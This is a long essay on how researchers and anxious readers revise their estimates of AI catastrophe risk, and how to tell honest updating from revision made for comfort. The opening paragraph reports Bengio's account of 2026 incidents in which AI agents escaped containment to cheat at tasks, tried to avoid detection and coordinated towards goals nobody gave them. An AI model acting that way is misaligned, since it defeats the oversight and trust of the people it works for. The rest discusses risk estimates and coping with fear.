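By September Bengio sounded quite different. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post on his own site about the summer's incidents, described agents that escaped containment to cheat at their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. Five days later, BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported his view that humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms.

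Bengio may not have changed his mind again between January and September. In January he was talking about what somebody could build, and in September about what companies had built. A person can believe that a solution is possible and also that the situation is getting worse. Without a number from either month, nobody can tell whether his estimate rose, fell or stayed the same. A reader who relaxed in January because Bengio had relaxed was copying his mood more than his estimate.

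### Reasons for moving

Bengio in January and Hinton in 2025 both pointed to developments in AI. Others found a mistake in their own reasoning. When Shah reviewed Carlsmith's report, he assigned his own probabilities to its six steps before looking at Carlsmith's, and got 3%. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he then decided that his probability for the fourth step, in which AI systems seek power and do enormous damage, was too low, and moved to about 4%. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, he would have had to raise that one by a third, for example from 45% to 60%. His reason applies to a single step, so anyone who disagrees knows which step to dispute. Shah added that differences of this size are tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

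Carlsmith's own change is bigger and harder to judge. The note he added to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in May 2022 gives the new figure without explaining it. He had called the original 5% "highly-unstable". Because the estimate is a product of six probabilities, raising each from about 61% to 68% would nearly double it. Someone could make all six adjustments without feeling that they had changed their mind about anything.

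Two reviewers argued that Carlsmith's estimate should be higher. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called 5% "much too low". In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli objects that the report asks whether we avoid a catastrophe, when it should ask whether we reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely, since we might get to 2070 unharmed and still be in danger. Carlsmith doesn't cite either argument as his reason for raising his estimate. In the 2023 essay, he says he has come to put less weight on his gut, which had always been more sceptical about doom than his arguments were. He is doing the reverse of what a frightened person does when she lets her feelings lower her estimate.

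Honest revision easily allows a jump of five points in a year. By the formula for checking weekly estimates, someone who starts at 5% has a total allowance of about 0.0475, and one five-point move uses 0.0025 of it. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues for frequent small moves in general. At 10%, the allowance of 0.09 would cover 900 moves of one point, or one every four days for ten years. A commenter there doubts that evidence arrives so steadily, and I think the doubt is fair. The same allowance also covers an estimate that stays the same for years and then changes sharply.

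One forum writer shows how much can depend on the discount a person applies to her own reasoning. For an earlier article, the writer of *My P(doom) is 17.42%* had worked through 11 claims and reached 37.5%. That seemed far too high, so the writer marked it down for various biases and ended at 3.38%. In odds, this is a cut by a factor of about 17, which means the discount was doing far more work than the arguments. A year later the answer was 17.42%, partly because some of the 11 probabilities had changed. With the same discount as before, the arguments alone would have had to give about 78%. If they gave less than that, the writer must have become less suspicious of them, and that needs a defence of its own. (The two decimal places need one as well.)

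Other people's opinions can also change an estimate. A writer on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, considers whether to conclude from the superforecasters' low figures that there is no AI risk. The writer had already lowered an estimate the last time forecasters produced that result, and refuses to keep doing so. This seems right to me, at least if the second panel largely repeated the first.

Some people lowered their estimates for political reasons. In *How did you update on AI safety in 2023?*, a commenter reports going from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had made governments take AI seriously, which the commenter hadn't foreseen. Three of the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave much the same reason. The size of the commenter's drop is believable. If firm government action would halve the risk, and the commenter had expected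 none, a fall from 30% to 25% implies that the commenter now gives such action a one-in-three chance.

An alarming incident can even lower an estimate in this way. In November 2026 Hinton compared the summer's incidents to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that he thought an AI "Chernobyl", such as a worldwide power cut or a week without electronic payments, might come that year or the next and might finally bring world leaders to their senses. Carlsmith's report also suggests that a frightening failure might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. He warns that it might not, since the world has had plenty of warnings about climate change.

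None of the researchers in the table says they changed their estimate because they felt better or worse, but it would be surprising if mood had played no part in any of the changes.

### Public numbers and private ones

A researcher's first public estimate may have been lower than his private one. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an earlier posting of Carlsmith's work, complains that people in the effective altruism movement have a record of understating AI risks in public. Coxon made a similar claim about AI companies when he resigned. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the media to sound reasonable, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If that's true, some of the people who now give higher numbers were already that worried and have only become more willing to say so, perhaps because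 10% no longer sounds mad.

Money and colleagues can push an estimate in the other direction. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced his move in November 2025 and put the chance that the technology of companies like Anthropic destroys humanity's future in double digits. That could mean 11% or 60%, so it may not be a change from his earlier "more than 10%". It does show that he hadn't talked himself into a comfortable number before taking the job.

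In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, readers pressed Carlsmith on whether he would keep it. One asked why he was willing to take shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. He agreed that this was a conflict of interest, said he would accept the shares for now, and promised to keep thinking about it. Another Anthropic employee was sure that the shares hardly affected his thinking, and suspected that his friends, his secure job and his wish not to hurt people's feelings affected it much more. Somebody replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. None of them could tell by introspection how much each thing influenced them, and a reader who has only the published number has even less to go on.

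We also hear mainly from researchers whose estimates have changed. Someone who has believed 5% since 2019 has little reason to announce it. Suppose that in one year 100 researchers raise their estimates and 100 lower theirs by the same amount, but 20 of the first group say so in public and only five of the second do. Readers would see four times as many accounts of rising estimates as of falling ones, although the average estimate hadn't changed. The imbalance could just as well run the other way, since a pessimist who becomes less worried also makes a good story.

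There are so many public statements that a reader can find a researcher whose change of mind suits any mood, and a single researcher may supply both reassurance and alarm. In the interview that 444 reported, Hinton said he didn't consider himself a doomer and still thought AI could bring a bright future, though humanity might turn out to have been better off without it. A month earlier he had put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. He probably meant both, but a frightened person can be reassured by the interview and then alarmed by the estimate.

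## First-person accounts of people who re-estimated the risk

Researchers who announce a new estimate rarely say whether revising it made them less afraid. Some other people have described their fear and what happened when they reassessed the risk. Few of them give estimates from both before and after, so their moods are easier to follow than their estimates.

### Avoiding a duty

A high estimate can be unwelcome because of what it would oblige a person to do. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that this is why part of him had resisted thinking about the subject. He wondered how he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years and he didn't make a big effort to prevent it.

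He had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in the same way, after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. He never read it, and went on eating meat with slight discomfort. Much later he cut down on meat because of climate change, and then found he cared more about the animals too.

With AI, too, Gowers took on a duty before he had worked out how large he thought the risk was. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had just won a Fields Medal and given up research to work on AI safety, asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and he decided at the same time to think harder about the question. Other people who dread what they would have to do if their estimate were high might also find the arguments easier to read once they have settled on something modest to do.

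When he did read them, he found that his objections had standard replies. He calls such objections "layer-1" arguments, the ones people think of when they first consider a subject. The common replies form the next layer, the answers to those replies form the one after, and so on. He had relied on layer-1 arguments in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was recorded in January 2025 but never released. His main argument was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. The usual reply is that a chess program will beat you whether or not it wants anything.

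An objection that has a standard reply may still be right, since the reply may be bad. But a person who didn't know about the reply has less reason for confidence than he thought. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to try to persuade anyone of a particular position. He hopes to nudge readers towards taking the problem seriously, and asks those who dismiss it because of such objections to answer the standard replies.

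A lower estimate might not have relieved him of the duty anyway. Tsimerman argues for involving mathematicians because they would save more than eight million lives on average if they cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that figure is the same whether the total risk is 30% or 3%. A forum commenter has described a selfish version of the calculation. Someone working on AI safety might have at most one chance in 10,000 of making the critical contribution, but she might live for a million years if all went well. Her expected gain is therefore up to 100 years, so she may conclude that being miserable now is worth it. Her misery comes mostly from the size of the possible gain, so she could halve her p(doom) without feeling any freer.

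### Looking for "most experts"

In 2023 a content writer asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how to live with the fear of AI catastrophe. She had first worried that a chatbot would take her job, and her employer had reassured the staff that it would keep using people "for now". Then she came across an interview with Hinton, and later a podcast with Yudkowsky. She spent about a month looking for an article saying that a few researchers feared the worst but most experts didn't, and she never found one.

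One woman found a survey of AI researchers with a median estimate of about 5%, and the superforecasters' figure of under 1%. The survey seemed reassuring, but she ended up spending every free moment looking for more estimates. She compared it to getting diagnoses from about 30 doctors. Her friends and family thought the subject was ridiculous, and she had lost the motivation to save money or look for a job she liked.

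A person with a master's degree in machine learning told her she could do some good by writing about what she was learning. Another answer was that it was plausible that AI would cause human extinction, and that supervolcanoes would too, though "plausible" turned out to mean only "not impossible". Somebody objected that the risk from supervolcanoes this century must be well under one in 10,000, because our ancestors had survived tens of millions of years of eruptions.

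The supervolcano comparison can comfort a reader who takes it to mean that the two risks are about the same size. If it means only that neither risk is zero, she has learned nothing about AI. Another problem, according to one participant, is that we know from the past roughly how often supervolcanoes cause disasters, while a probability of AI doom describes our own confusion, and doom may not be possible at all. That's true, but it may also be impossible to prevent. The content writer wrote her post while she was still frightened, so we can't tell from it whether any of these answers helped.

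### Calm without a lower estimate

In the clearest report of fear easing without a change in belief, a LessWrong member noticed that their mood improved during periods when they deliberately avoided the topic of AI risk. The improvement seems to have been temporary, since the member was having a particularly bad time when they wrote. They had also gone to a therapist for two sessions and met with blank looks. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that some people have a high p(doom) and no anxiety or depression.

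A 21-year-old on another thread reported a more lasting change. After a depression and a breakup, they had worked hard on their mental health with meditation and coaching, and no longer felt stressed about a catastrophe they still called possible and perhaps likely. They said they had become more ambitious and had better judgement than when they were afraid. The person they were advising worried that deep calm could turn into an unfounded belief that everything would be fine. The 21-year-old agreed that calm could lead people to do less than they should, and said that people can be calm and still act, but only with effort.

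*Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), by a mother of three who helps people with this fear, describes a way to reach that kind of calm. She sets aside the question of whether doom is coming. She pictures the future she had expected and what she loved about it, then reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction. Next she pictures the world she now believes in and lets the anger and sadness build until they subside. Finally, she stretches, drinks some water and gets on with her day. She repeats this as often as she needs to.

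Her method suits a person who is nearly certain of catastrophe. If people with an estimate of 10% grieve as though they have already lost the future, they are mourning something they think will probably survive. They might begin to treat the loss as settled, and their estimate could rise without any new evidence. The same essay advises readers not to put off all their enjoyment until retirement, which is fairly safe advice at any estimate. But someone who stops saving altogether is acting as if the risk were far higher than 10%.

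The essay didn't help everyone. One reader thanked the writer for the attempt but said they were still not okay. They envied their wife, who as far as they knew had never heard of these beliefs, and they thought it was time to leave the site.

A recent graduate working in technology struggled mainly with uncertainty. Other people's arguments that the bad outcomes wouldn't happen, or were far off, hadn't stopped his stress. Writing about possible solutions gave him some relief. He then noticed that he had similar thoughts about his lease, which would end in a year, and his hobbies, which an injury could stop. He concluded that he was uncomfortable with anything ending, and began meditating and paying attention to the present. He feared losing his job as well as misaligned AI, so his experience may not apply to someone who fears only extinction.

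Taking part in the work seems to have helped some people too. Another forum member grew more and more anxious about extinction for about a year from March 2023. They later wrote that they were no longer anxious about the end of the world, only about talking to people and preparing presentations. They still felt depressed when they weren't taking action.

A LessWrong commenter suspected that a person who truly believed in the danger from AI ought to feel more afraid, and pictured the catastrophe to check whether any part of the belief seemed false. The commenter felt a calm sadness, and decided that a threat more than minutes away shouldn't make the body prepare to fight or run.

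### Whether the fear comes from somewhere else

In "Here's the exit", a 2022 essay on LessWrong, Valentine claims that many people fixated on AI doom are caught in a bodily state of stress that began with something else. Valentine thinks they have learned to distract themselves from an old pain. Since they can't get away from it, they project it onto the world, and whenever they feel a little of it they think they are sensing the danger from AI. Valentine compares this to alcoholism, in which drinking numbs a feeling without dealing with its cause. Valentine's remedy is to turn towards the pain until the urge to escape it fades. Valentine sees little point in such people working on AI risk before they have done this, or at least learned to notice and stop the pattern.

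One reader of the essay described two friends who seemed to mistake an anxiety problem for fear about the environment. This kept them from getting help, and every news story about pollution made them worse. Another reader said the essay would have been excellent advice for their younger self but still thought AI might kill everyone, so for that reader, at least, the fear and the belief had different causes.

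Other readers said that they experienced nothing like this and still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Valentine answered that the essay wasn't meant for them. This is a fair reply, but readers still need a way to tell which group they are in, and they can't tell from a racing heart at the thought of AI. One critic complained that the same argument could be used to dismiss anything a person cares about, even a baseball team, especially if any disagreement counts as a symptom. Another reader accepted that fear often leads to bad decisions but rejected the idea that people must deal with it first, because people have done most good work while still coming to terms with their feelings.

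The strongest reply is that a belief's emotional cause doesn't determine whether it is true. Suppose a woman who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% discovers that her panic began with her father's death. If the panic was her only reason for saying 40%, she should drop that estimate. But Carlsmith's six steps are as likely as they were before her discovery, so she has to reassess the arguments. Her new estimate might be 5%, or 40% again.

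A sympathetic reader of Valentine's essay found it suspicious that the people most afraid of building advanced AI are often the most afraid of failing to build it. Someone replied that both fears could follow from one belief about how powerful AI will be. During the Second World War, a person who thought nuclear weapons would decide the outcome had reason to consider them both vital and very dangerous.

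On a different thread, a commenter wondered whether the whole community had a shared mental illness, in which people whose unhappy childhoods had taught them to distrust the powerful kept confirming one another's gloomy predictions. The commenter also noticed that the calmer and more grounded they felt, the more sense it made to take AI risk seriously. That is some evidence against the suspicion in their own case, but weak evidence about AI, because calm people can be mistaken. Groups can also make good news unwelcome. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that lowering one's estimate of the risk may mean admitting that one's own project was less worthwhile than one had thought.

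### When the estimate itself changed

Zack Korman, who works in cybersecurity, was reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and worrying about AI doom in 2016. According to Shapira, in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Korman now expects smaller security failures to give people plenty of chances to learn and, if necessary, to stop. Shapira objects that he can't see who could stop every company. Korman still has some worries about AI, since he has written that the focus on extinction will itself get people killed.

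By contrast, the economics blogger Noah Smith raised his estimate. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he answers readers who had asked why a recent post was so gloomy. He says he had been in a bad mood because his rabbit was sick, and it had darkened his picture of a future in which AI takes over from humanity. Apart from his mood, he says he has become much more worried than he was three years earlier about AI killing people. In 2023 he had argued that chatbots could only talk, so they could destroy us only by persuading us to do it or by teaching somebody how. He still thinks he was probably right about the chatbots of that time.

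In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist who practised hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles describes a smaller shift. Living through predictions of nuclear winter and climate disaster had made him sceptical of warnings about AI. He then asked an AI system how AI could cause extinction, and some of its ideas struck him as alarmingly plausible. His experience is weaker evidence than it feels, because an extinction would have left nobody to report it. The AI system's plausible ideas aren't strong evidence either.

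Most of these accounts fit only loosely into the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Closest accounts |
|---|---|
| Estimate fell and fear fell | Korman, if he also became calmer; Shendruk, if calling the 10% a hunch lowered her own estimate |
| Estimate fell and fear stayed | The content writer, if the low figures lowered her estimate for a while |
| Estimate stayed and fear fell | The LessWrong member who avoided the topic; probably the 21-year-old |
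| Estimate rose | Noahpinion; The American Conservative's columnist; probably Gowers, who takes the risk more seriously than he did |

None of these accounts clearly describes someone whose estimate and fear both fell, which is the result people hope for when they revise their estimate to feel better. Such cases may be common but go unreported, because someone who decides the danger is small and feels better has little reason to say so on a forum about the danger.

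The accounts also can't show what caused the relief. The 21-year-old took up meditation and coaching while recovering from a breakup, and might have felt better a year later without either. Like some patients in the cancer trials, people who ask for help at their worst may improve anyway. Those who looked back relied on memory, and someone who is calm today may misremember how sure of doom she was. The forums also have little record of how people fare after they leave. If the reader who envied his wife did give up the site and feel better, those still on it probably wouldn't hear about it.

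## How to tell an honest revision from one made for comfort

Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% on Friday, reads about the subject all weekend, and on Sunday night puts it at 15% and feels much better. She may have learned something, or she may have found reasons to lower her estimate because she wanted to feel better. She can look for the answer by checking how she got from one number to the other. Asking herself whether she was being honest won't settle it, because the people in Engelmann's experiments leaned towards the safe answer while trying to be accurate.

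### Turning the argument round

Julia Galef, who co-founded an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, recommends a selective sceptic test, in which you ask whether you would find a piece of evidence convincing if it supported the opposite conclusion. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's 'The Scout Mindset'* (2022) recounts how she used it while writing a book against "soldier mindset", the habit of defending one's beliefs as if under attack. She came across a study claiming that this habit makes people successful, looked for flaws in its methods and found plenty. Then she imagined that it had found the opposite, and realised she would have wanted it for her book. She rechecked the other studies she had planned to cite and dropped most of them.

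The woman can do the same with whatever reassured her. For example, she can ask whether a complaint about missing data would have impressed her if the figure had been low.

The test can miss a bias in what the woman chose to examine. Discover's *The Problem of Selective Skepticism* points out that a person who looks critically at only one side of a dispute may find real problems there and still end up with a lopsided view. Her objections to Yudkowsky could all be sound, and she would still need to look for holes in Cantrill's arguments. Being clever doesn't protect her either. According to Skeptic's *The Selective Rationality Trap*, the political scientist Dan Kahan found that people with higher cognitive ability are often better at rationalising beliefs tied to their identity.

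Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested an instruction very close to Galef's question. In one of their two experiments, people assessed research on the death penalty. Some read instructions to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror. Others, according to *How to get people to overcome their bias*, had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the same study equally highly if its results had come out the other way. The second instruction reduced bias more, both here and in the other experiment, which was about testing first impressions of someone's personality. This makes sense, because telling people to be fair doesn't help if they believe they already are.

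Later results are mixed. In a preregistered study published in 2023, researchers compared three techniques and found little evidence that considering the opposite helped. None of the three significantly reduced people's tendency to judge new evidence by whether it suited them. A broader kind of training did better in an experiment with 290 graduate students. They solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and didn't know that it tested them for bias. Those who had already taken the training were 29% less likely to choose the inferior answer that fitted their first hypothesis. But the case had a better answer to find, and the students had completed a whole training session rather than just asking themselves one question.

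Considering the opposite may also help when someone is stuck on a number. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts' judgements moved less towards a figure they had been given if they first listed arguments against it. A reader stuck on 10% could list reasons it might be wrong, as long as she includes reasons it might be too low.

A frightened mother who tries to imagine someone else's view should choose that person carefully. National Affairs' *Questionable Decisions* summarises research in which people who imagined an opponent's perspective on an issue became less open to the opposing view, apparently because they saw the opponent's values as unlike their own. The effect was weaker when the imagined opponent shared most of their values. She may therefore be more open to another view if she imagines a calm mother who has read the same articles than if she imagines the head of a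 chip company.

### Starting from the answer

In Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007), one of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and unreliable signs, such as a blue stamp, hint at which. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and none that favours A. From his conclusion we can learn which owner paid him, but little about where the diamond is. A curious person lists the signs for both boxes before writing that B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond, so her number depends on the signs.

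So the woman can ask whether she would have reached 15% whatever she had read. If she decided on Saturday morning that she needed a number below 20% to be able to work on Monday, then the essays she read afterwards aren't why she lowered it. Yudkowsky compares this to a driver who can't face the cost of new brakes and looks for reasons why the squealing is harmless. The driver's safety depends on the rule he is actually following, which is never to pay for an expensive repair, and not on how good his excuses are.

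*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that nobody thinks this way. Its writer always begins with an intuitive conclusion and then looks for arguments, because without a conclusion they wouldn't know where to look. Several commenters answered that a conclusion you are still willing to drop isn't a bottom line in Yudkowsky's sense. A mathematician usually sets out to prove a theorem she already believes, and that doesn't make the proof less valid. One commenter suggested also writing down the rival conclusions and building a case for each.

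Even an argument made to support a conclusion chosen in advance can be some evidence, since it is usually harder to make a good case for something false. If the woman spends a weekend looking for the best reasons to be calm and finds only weak ones, she should probably become a little more worried.

This test works better on oneself than on other people, and works best with a written record. Yudkowsky warns against using it as an all-purpose reply to unwelcome conclusions, because a hired arguer may say that the sun is shining and be right. According to Quillette, Darwin immediately wrote down any fact that went against his theory, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. If the woman kept notes over the weekend and they contain nothing alarming, she either read a very one-sided selection or stopped writing when she disliked what she read.

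### Planning for the worst before weighing it

People can find a possibility so frightening that they never assess it. Yudkowsky's *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008) suggests assuming that the bad outcome is true and working out in detail what you would do, before asking how likely it is. A man who fears redundancy can calculate how long his savings would last and look at the local job market. Once he has a plan, he can judge more fairly whether he will keep his job. Galef has similarly noticed that the urge to say "that's not true" weakens once she knows what she would do if it were.

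Gowers did something similar when he agreed to join an advisory panel before working out how worried he ought to be. The woman could decide what she would do if she settled permanently on 60%. Perhaps she would write to her representative twice a year, give some money to a research group and take the children to see their grandparents more often. She could bear all of that, so she has less need for the number to be low.

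The technique fits extinction badly in one respect. Yudkowsky reassures readers that people do get over things, and cites new quadriplegics, who after six months are less sad than they expected to be. That reassurance doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to get over it. But she can plan for living with a high probability of extinction, as the mother did with her therapist.

He also claims that visualising a feared world does no harm if it isn't real. That seems too confident. Sunstein's studies suggest that a danger becomes more frightening when it is easier to picture, and Carlsmith cautions that making AI doom more vivid isn't always productive. A person who has spent an hour on her plan and keeps returning to the images should stop. Having a plan removes one reason for getting her eventual estimate wrong, but it doesn't show that the estimate is right.

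### From 60% to 15%

How much evidence would justify the woman's weekend? It is easiest to work this out in odds. A probability of 60% means odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and 15% means 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18. The rule for revising odds is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

Her odds have fallen by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 0.176, or about 8.5. To justify that drop, what she learned must be about 8.5 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The website Clearer Thinking calls this comparison the Question of Evidence and recommends making it for any evidence.

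A factor of 8.5 is a lot to get from a few essays. Suppose she read that a government had passed a strict safety law. Governments might do that in either world, so the law may be only 1.5 times as likely in the safe one. That would lower her estimate from 60% to 50%. To reach 15%, she would need three independent discoveries, each about twice as likely in the safe world.

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe would be just as likely to sleep badly on Thursday whether or not AI was going to kill everyone in 2034, so a bad night isn't evidence either way and her estimate should stay where it was. The same goes for a good night's sleep on Saturday. But if she had said 15% for months and jumped to 60% at three in the morning after a frightening podcast, she doesn't need new evidence to go back to 15%, because she is correcting a mistake.

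She may instead discover that the 60% was borrowed, perhaps from a friend who got it from a podcast guest whose reasons neither of them ever examined. Because she never had a considered estimate to weigh new evidence against, she can set the 60% aside and start afresh, and she might well arrive at 15%. But she has to check that the 15% isn't borrowed too. Finding an error in an argument she had relied on can also justify a large drop, but only to the estimate she would hold without that argument.

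The weakness of the calculation is that she chooses the ratios herself. Giving each of her three discoveries a factor of 1.5 brings her estimate to about 31%, while a factor of 2 brings it to about 16%. Few people could say which factor is right, and a person who wants to be calm will find 2 more natural. An observer who knew only her numbers from Friday and Sunday couldn't tell whether she had been biased, since that depends on how strong the evidence was. The calculation is good at catching revisions that would need a factor of 50 but are based only on a mood.

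### What you expect to believe later

A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If it doesn't, she already has reason to change it. Say she is now at 20% and thinks that a month's reading will leave her at either 40% or 10%. Then she should expect to end up at 40% one time in three, because

⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 10% = 20%

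If she feels almost certain that her estimate will be 10% after her reading, that expectation is inconsistent with her current estimate. Either her estimate should be close to 10% today, or she has chosen her reading to reach that number.

The woman can use this to examine her weekend. Suppose that on Friday she thought a fair selection of reading would move her from 60% to either 15% or 80%. She should then have given the higher figure about a 69% chance. If she chose six calming essays knowing they wouldn't leave her at 80%, her drop to 15% mostly reflects her choice of essays.

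Carlsmith uses the same rule to show that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Someone at 5% who gives herself even odds of reaching 20% is contradicting herself, because that possibility alone makes her expected future estimate at least 10%. The limit also applies to people who are nearly sure of doom. Someone at 99.99% is implying that she has less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

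He applied this to the 5% estimate in his own report. He had also put the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 at 65%, so the two figures implied a danger of only about 8% once such machines existed. He imagined facing a machine that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, and expected to feel much more than 8% scared. He concluded that 5% had been too low.

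The rule lets you predict which way your estimate will probably move, though people often misread it as saying you can't. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead, and you think one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see an all-clear sign in a mile. There is a four in five chance that you will see no sign and your risk will rise to 10%, and a one in five chance that you will see the sign and your risk will drop to zero. You expect to become more worried, but only by two points. Similarly, a person who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe can expect her worry to rise as the technology arrives. But if it leaps to 50% merely because the technology arrived on schedule, something other than that evidence is moving it.

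The rule that someone should adopt now the estimate she expects to hold later assumes that she will have good reasons for the later one. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate in the departure lounge because of that. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self because that self will have seen more, though he calls this a judgement call. He also warns against keeping an old estimate for the sake of consistency. Sometimes it was just wrong, and then it is best to say "oops" and change it. A sudden large change therefore doesn't prove dishonesty, but it is a reason to look for the cause.

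### Raising an estimate for the wrong reasons

All of this also applies to people whose estimates go up. Matuschak's notes on Galef's *The Scout Mindset* list motives for defending a belief, including fitting into a group, looking good to others, feeling good about oneself and keeping up morale for something hard. A student who joins an AI safety group where everyone says 50% may find that saying 5% makes her sound naive. A high estimate can also make ordinary work feel important.

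Raising one's estimate can also be a form of self-protection. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Ruby, a LessWrong writer and parent who thinks doom very likely, admits to feeling a pull to raise the number further. Uncertainty is hard to bear, and knowing the worst would be easier. Bad news also hurts less when there is no hope left to lose. Ruby resists the pull because nobody has built superintelligence before and some of the assumptions behind the pessimism may be wrong. In the comments, a reader who put the probability of doom above 99% was asked what they knew that other pessimists didn't.

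Raising an estimate of catastrophe from 15% to 60% requires evidence that is 8.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Coxon's resignation is much weaker evidence than that. Thousands of people work at AI companies, so one of them might well resign in alarm even if the danger were small. If such a resignation had a 90% chance of happening if a catastrophe were coming and a 60% chance if not, it should raise the estimate from 15% to about 21%.

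The selective sceptic test also works in this direction. Carlsmith overheard a worried researcher say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. Someone who reasons like that will grow more afraid whatever happens.

Galef's conformity test helps detect views that people hold in order to belong. To use it, you imagine that the person you agree with has changed their mind, then consider whether you would still hold the view and feel able to defend it to them. For example, would the student stay at 50% if Yudkowsky announced that he had dropped to 5%? A "no" shows that the estimate isn't her own, which she may not have noticed. It doesn't show that 50% is wrong, and people who defer to an expert ought to move when the expert does.

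### Whether comfort can be a reason to believe

One could accept all this and still argue that perhaps she should believe a false estimate of 1% if it lets her sleep and harms nobody.

The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford gave the classic answer in "The Ethics of Belief". A shipowner is about to send an old ship to sea with emigrants on board. He doubts that it is safe, but he reminds himself of its many safe voyages, stifles his doubts and watches it leave without worry. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths, however sincere he was, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived.

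William James replied in "The Will to Believe" that Clifford was too afraid of being wrong. James thought we may let our hopes decide a question when the evidence can't settle it, the choice matters a great deal, and refusing to choose has the same effect as choosing. Some beliefs also help make themselves true. A man who trusts that a new acquaintance likes him will act friendlier, which makes him easier to like.

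James's permission to believe what the evidence doesn't settle fits AI poorly, even though the evidence is unsettled and the stakes are very large. Nobody has to choose between believing in doom and believing in safety. A person can believe the risk is 15%, or "somewhere between 2% and 30%", and get on with her life. Her confidence also won't make AI safer in the way that trust makes a friendship likelier. Confidence might help a researcher keep working on a hard problem, but he can get the same motivation from believing that his work has some chance of helping, which may well be true. James's permission would also cover a person who prefers to believe in doom, and few people who want comfort would grant her that.

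Clifford's rule is harder to accept in full, because taken strictly it would forbid almost any definite opinion about AI. His shipowner example is persuasive largely because other people were on the ship. An engineer who signs off a safety test is in a similar position to the shipowner, and she shouldn't calm herself with an estimate she can't support. A retired man with no influence over AI wrongs almost no one by being too hopeful, though he still votes and advises his grandchildren.

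Psychologists once seemed to have evidence for James's view. In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people tend to have "positive illusions" that help them to be happy and productive. Such people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about their own futures. Randall Colvin and Jack Block objected in 1994 that many of the studies had no good measure of the truth, so they couldn't show which flattering beliefs were illusions. Colvin and Block later worked with David Funder to compare people's views of themselves with other people's assessments of them, and found that self-flatterers tended to have poorer social skills. Even if Taylor and Brown were right, they were writing mainly about how people see themselves, and thinking you drive slightly better than you do is a much smaller distortion than lowering your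 estimate of the chance of human extinction from 15% to 1%.

A related idea holds that depressed people see the world more accurately than others do. It comes from experiments Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979, in which students pressed a button and judged how much control it gave them over a light. Students who weren't depressed sometimes thought they had control when they had none, while depressed students were more accurate. If this were generally true, a frightened person might reasonably suspect that any calm she achieved was a delusion. But in 2022 Amelia Dev, Don Moore and two colleagues repeated the button task in a larger preregistered study with better measures and found no link between depressive symptoms and accuracy. Dolan's results support the same conclusion.

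### Leaving the number alone

After these checks, the woman may decide that the weekend's reading justified lowering her estimate to 40% and no further. She is still frightened, but she can leave the estimate there and change how often she thinks about it. Like defusion, this requires no argument about AI.

Ruby would be wary of this. In the *Slow Guide*, believing in the danger but never thinking about it is hardly better than not believing in it, and deliberate distraction is a kind of pretending. The guide does accept some changes of attention, such as writing down what one is grateful for, because this puts good things beside the bad ones instead of shutting the bad ones out, as an addictive video game does. It also says that one should spend some of one's time looking at doom, but not all of it. Ruby thinks most people look far too little, and chooses to err on the side of looking too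 much, but that view of most people doesn't describe a woman who has just spent a whole weekend on the subject.

She needs to stay able to respond if something changes. She could write "40%" on a card with the date, her three main reasons, and what would make her think again, such as a new survey of researchers or a vote on a safety law. If a thought about AI comes up and nothing on that list has happened, she can leave it until something does.
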